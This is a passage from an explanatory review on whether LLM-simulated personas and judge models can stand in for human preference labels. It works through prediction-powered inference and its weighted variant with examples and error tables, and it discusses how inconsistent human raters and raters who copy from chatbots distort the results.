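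The most popular design was the same among simulated and real participants in 53% of the choices. This is not impressive, since some tests had only two options. In 44% of the choices, the simulated split of votes differed significantly from the real one. Neither removing the descriptive details from the personas nor describing people one by one made a detectable difference.

GPT-5.2, a newer reasoning model, picked the real favourite 65% of the time. Kuric and colleagues did not find this improvement significant, but 78 choices are too few to rule out a real gain of that size. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, the testing platform that supplied the data.

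Here the simulated votes were usually spread too evenly, while Pew's twins gave nearly unanimous answers to some questions. The prompting method may explain part of this difference, because a model that writes 20 participants' answers at once may vary them more than if it wrote each separately. Developers therefore can't assume that simulated people always agree with each other more than real people do.

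### Stable answers that don't match people

Jahn, Klinke and colleagues tested the consistency and accuracy of simulated respondents with a survey about plant-based meat, repeated in three weekly waves. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a summary on their research centre's blog, reports that they collected three human samples through Prolific and generated 21 synthetic samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They scored how often results from one wave held up in another.

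| Source of the answers | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| A model that writes all the respondents from one prompt | 0.59 |
| A model that builds respondents step by step | 0.75 |
| A model that first invents varied personas, then expands them | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best method made synthetic samples almost as repeatable as human ones. But agreement with the human samples stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. Some of the Prolific participants may have used chatbots, but at the rates of use found in the donated chat logs, this could explain little of the gap.

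If a developer runs the same personas twice and gets the same labels, that shows the procedure is stable. To find out whether the labels resemble anyone's preferences, the developer has to compare them with data from people.

### The case for personas

Interviews have produced the strongest results for individuals. Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 people from long interviews and had GPT-4o answer survey questions as each of them. *AI-generated survey data* gives the twins' normalised accuracy as 0.85, which is their accuracy divided by the people's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers when asked again, a twin with a score of 0.85 gets 68% of that person's answers right. The interviews gave no advantage in economic games, where participants make decisions about money instead of describing themselves.

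This score is much better than anything in *PRISM-X*, but many survey questions ask about stable facts and attitudes that come up in an interview. An interview is unlikely to reveal whether someone likes bullet points. Peng and colleagues' results also show that a twin can reach fairly high accuracy by giving common answers.

*Synthetic respondents*, another review, describes a study in which simulated consumers' group ranking of personal care products reached 90% of the reliability that real consumers achieve when asked twice. The individual scores were too close together to show how much people liked any one product, but a company could still use the ranking if it only wanted to know which of its products would do best.

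Some evidence also supports basing personas on past judgments. Annotators' earlier labels helped with subjective pairs in the Skywork experiments, but those labels came from a small group. The evidence that past judgments capture individual taste is weaker. In *PRISM-X*, people rated the model tuned to their own past ratings only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the model trained on everyone's. Much of what a persona learns from past judgments may therefore be what most people like.

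Kang (2025) defends personas differently, arguing that replacing people with personas amounts to changing the population tested, like moving a trial from one city to another, if two conditions hold. The method under development must receive only total results, such as a win rate, and the verdicts must depend only on the answers submitted, not on what produced them. A developer can then improve a chatbot using personas by the same procedure as with people.

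The argument explains when a test with personas is legitimate, but it doesn't make the personas resemble the people they replace. A persona that prefers text from its own model family can satisfy the second condition, as long as it reacts only to the text, and its bias then becomes a trait of the simulated population. Comparing finished chatbots by overall win rate can meet the first condition, but a dataset that stores every persona's label does not, because training can pick up patterns that a total would hide, such as near-unanimity within a group.

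### Why averages can be right when individuals are wrong

Wrong answers for individuals can cancel out in a total. Suppose that half of the raters for the loan pair are older and half are younger, and that 60% of the older ones and 30% of the younger ones prefer A. Three simulations could all reproduce the correct total of 45%:

| Simulation | Older personas choosing A | Younger personas choosing A | Total for A | Matches with the real person |
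|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A to a random 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 50.5% |
| Copies each group's true rate | 60% | 30% | 45% | 55% |
| Exaggerates the groups | 90% | 0% | 45% | 64% |

The first simulation uses no information about the people it simulates and still gets the total exactly right. The third widens the gap between the groups from 30 points to 90, yet it matches individuals most often, just as a judge model that always picks the popular answer does. A developer who chose the simulator that matched individuals most often would therefore choose the one that stereotypes most.

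A correct average is enough to decide which of several finished chatbots people like best overall, and the twins in *PRISM-X* came close to producing one. But a reward model for a chatbot that treats everyone alike learns from how people split on each pair, or at least on each kind of pair, so errors that cancel out in the average still affect it. If personas favour A too often on loans and too rarely on job applications, the overall average may be correct even though the reward model learns to overrate A on loans and underrate it on job applications.

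The design study by Kuric and colleagues is the closest test of this requirement because it compared the split of votes on each choice. GPT-4.1's split differed significantly from the human one on almost half of the choices. Nobody appears to have run the same test on pairs of chatbot replies with enough people per pair to measure the split well.

A chatbot that adapts to its users needs simulated preferences that are correct for groups or for individuals. In the example, a chatbot trained on the third simulation would learn that older users prefer A by a reward difference of 2.20, when the true difference is 0.41. It would then send a ready-made message to nearly every older user, including the 40% who would have preferred the advice.

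## Estimating human preferences from mixed human and model labels

A developer can estimate what people prefer using a biased model, as long as the developer measures the bias. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, measures it with a small random sample of items that both people and the model label. The developer averages the model's labels over a large set of items, then adds the average difference (human label minus model label) from the small sample.

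Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer chatbot A's answers to chatbot B's. A judge model compares them on 10,000 prompts and prefers A on 70%. On another 500 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, a person and the model both choose. People prefer A on 58% of these and the model prefers A on 69%, so:

corrected estimate = 70% + (58% − 69%) = 59%

The estimate is slightly above the 58% from the human labels alone because the model chose A slightly less often on the shared prompts than on the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to be unfavourable to A. Unlike an analyst using the mixture formula, the developer doesn't have to guess how many labels came from a model.

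### When the model's labels help

The estimate has two sources of sampling error:

(standard error)² = (d − g²) / n + m(1 − m) / N

Here d is the share of shared prompts on which the person and the model disagree, g is the gap between their averages (0.11), and m is the rate at which the model chooses A (0.70). There are n = 500 shared prompts and N = 10,000 others. When the person and the model agree, the difference between their labels is zero, so the noise in the correction comes from their disagreements.

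If the human and model labels disagree on 15% of the shared prompts, the standard error of the combined estimate is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human labels alone. Adding the model labels stops helping when disagreement reaches about 25%. At 35%, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because people are inconsistent. In *PRISM-X*, even a perfect predictor of participants' preferences would have missed about 12% of their recorded choices.

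A weighted version avoids most of the loss. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the model's contribution by a number λ:

estimate = human average + λ · (model's average on the 10,000 − model's average on the 500)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value is the covariance between the human and model choices, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the model's choices. In the example, the best λ is 0.71 at 15% disagreement and 0.27 at 35%.

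| Person and model disagree on | Error, human labels alone | Error, original method | Error, weighted version | Human labels that would give the weighted version's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.2 points | 1.7 points | 1.6 points | about 940 |
| 35% | 2.2 points | 2.6 points | 2.1 points | about 535 |

Adding more model labels soon stops helping. Even with an unlimited number of them, the 500 human labels in the first row would be equivalent to at most about 980 human labels.

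The weighted version is never worse than human labels alone in very large samples, but it can be in small ones, because estimating the weight λ from the data adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the weighted version improves on human labels alone only if the correlation between human and model labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.04 with 500 human labels and 0.14 with 50.

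### Tests on chatbot comparisons

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested several corrections on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pairing. They kept a random tenth of the votes as the human sample, hid the rest, and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits and counted how often a 90% confidence interval contained the true win rate.

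In three of the six combinations of judge and pairing, intervals based only on the judge's labels never contained the true rate. Intervals from the weighted version contained it close to 90% of the time in all six. The correction formula used earlier for AI detectors also gave intervals that contained the true rate, but they were 76 to 96 points wide. For Claude against Qwen3, the formula's denominator (the judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate) was only 0.14, so the formula magnified sampling errors about sevenfold.

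The weighted intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. Using only the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample, the usual formula would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. The method therefore removed the judges' bias but apparently did not reduce the number of human labels needed. This is unsurprising because the samples were so small and, for the Qwen3 pairing, the correlation between judge and voters was only about 0.14.

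A judge can also be useful on some prompts and misleading on others. If its choices tend to match people's on programming but oppose them on personal advice, the overall correlation may be near zero, and the weighted version will discard the model's labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes using the human sample to find the kinds of prompts on which the model is informative, then using its labels only for those. Applying the same filter to the shared and unshared prompts keeps the estimate unbiased.

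Larger samples give better results, at least in simulation. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to leaderboards, where uncertainty can be large. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29. The researchers ranked ten models using 10,000 comparisons with simulated human votes and another 30,000 prompts that only a panel of judge models had scored. The judges' scores narrowed the confidence intervals by 19%, about as much as 50% more votes would have. The share of trials that recovered the exact ranking rose from 29% to 36%.

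However, the votes came from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, instead of people. The model always gives the same verdict on the same pair of answers, and its verdicts may be closer to the judges' than people's are, so the savings with human voters could be smaller.

Sargent and colleagues also prove a limit on replacing human votes with model judgments. A perfect model judge would make further human votes unnecessary. But if people's choices are noisy, and the chance of asking them about a given pair of chatbots falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of votes.

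### Choosing the shared sample

The basic method assumes that people label a random sample. This assumption often fails on leaderboards, which ask people to compare the most closely matched models, and when developers send people only the items on which a model is unsure. Weighting each human label by the inverse of its probability of being collected corrects for this. If people judge 10% of the prompts on which the model is unsure and 1% of the others, each label from the second group counts ten times as much as one from the first.

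Skipping this step can make the intervals unreliable. In one simulation by Sargent and colleagues, most comparisons involved the five models leading at the time. For at least one pair of models, the ordinary weighted version's 90% intervals almost never contained the true difference in score. With inverse weights, every pair's intervals contained it at least 88% of the time.

The model's labels must also be independent of the human labels used to correct them. A developer might break this condition by rewriting the judge's instructions until its choices match the 500 human labels. Suppose this brings the model's rate for A down to 58% on the shared prompts but only to 65% on the other 10,000. The measured gap is then zero, so the corrected estimate is 65% instead of 59%. Tuning the judge on a separate set of human labels avoids the problem.

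### From an average to a reward model

A corrected average of 59% is enough to compare two chatbots, but the developer can't tell from it which of the model's 10,000 labels to change. *PPI++* offers a way to correct the training itself. The developer takes the average penalty for the model's labels on the 10,000 prompts, adds the average penalty for the human labels on the 500, and subtracts the average penalty for the model's labels on the same 500.

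This works for a simple reward with a few weights, such as one for clarity and one for stance, because fitting the Bradley-Terry formula is then an ordinary logistic regression. It is risky for a large neural network. Where a person chose A and the model chose B, the human penalty minus the model penalty is −(r(A) − r(B)), which has no lower limit. A network flexible enough to treat those prompts separately could keep reducing the total by raising r(A) further above r(B).

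The gap between people and the model can also vary by topic. An average gap of 11 points could come from no gap on programming and a 22-point gap on advice. Correcting each topic separately requires enough human labels in each. If the developer splits the 500 labels evenly over ten topics, the standard error for each topic is about 5.4 points, even at 15% disagreement.

### What the human labels measure

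The correction assumes that the human sample is accurate, but people's answers can be unreliable even when they don't use AI. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one rater in the PRISM dataset scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When PRISM raters scored nearly identical exchanges more than once, their scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, ratings of equivalent prompts with different wording differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

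The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which identical exchanges received scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference, as with the greeting. Another 14 seemed to reflect opinions formed on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Because the cases were chosen for inconsistency, these proportions don't show how often raters in general lack a preference.

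The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half, so inconsistency did not simply average out. This is why removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Carelessness may explain some of the inconsistency, but raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it.

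The 18.6% figure is for harm ratings, so it may not apply to choices between two answers. It also doesn't show that the filtered verdicts were better. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 can hardly be inconsistent, so the filter may partly have selected people with extreme views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of human errors on checks of whether a model's answers are correct. The same formula applies to preferences:

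recorded share = s · t + f · (1 − t)

Here t is the share of people who prefer A, s is the chance that someone who prefers A is recorded as choosing it, and f is the chance that someone who prefers B is recorded as choosing A. If one answer in five is a coin flip, s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so a recorded 59% implies that t is 61%. If instead one in five people who prefer B click A, perhaps because it appears first, and nobody makes the opposite mistake, the same 59% implies that t is 49%, so B is slightly more popular. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not distinguish these two cases.

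A developer who checks factual answers can estimate s and f with experts' help, but there is no answer key for preferences, and some people have no preference that a label could misreport. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking a small subset of questions again, with new wording or the answers in a different order. This can expose random clicking and a habit of choosing the first answer. It can't detect that raters interpret "helpful" differently from one another if each rater is consistent.

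### Errors that the correction leaves in place

Secret AI use in the human sample weakens the correction and also makes the result look more precise. In the worked example, suppose that person and model really disagree on 15% of prompts, but some raters copy their answers from the judge model itself:

| Human labels copied from the judge | Corrected estimate | Apparent standard error |
|---|---|---|
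| None | 59.0% | 1.7 points |
| 1% | 59.1% | 1.7 points |
| 20% | 61.2% | 1.6 points |
| All | 70.0% | 0.5 points |

At a copying rate of 1%, the rate in the Prolific chat logs, the error is negligible. At 20%, the error is larger than the estimate's standard error, and the weighted version would also give the model more weight, because the copied labels make it look more accurate. If raters copied from a different chatbot, the error would depend on that chatbot's preferences.

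Since the method needs only a few hundred human labels, a developer could collect them under supervision. Statistical alternatives that don't use a trusted sample require a strong assumption. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect sets of labels, but it assumes that their errors are independent given each item's true label and recorded features. Raters who secretly use the same chatbot and judge models with the same unrecorded biases both violate that assumption.

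The correction also can't reveal a preference for a reply that nobody was shown. If both replies about the £400 loan treat the money as a debt with a deadline, the developer could estimate support for A to within a fraction of a percentage point and still not learn that most people would have preferred a reply that treated the money as family help.

If years of chatbot use have made people fonder of bulleted answers, a careful human sample will accurately reflect this preference, and correcting the estimate with that sample will move it towards bulleted answers. The corrected estimate is a sound measure of what people prefer now, but not of what they would have preferred if they hadn't used chatbots.
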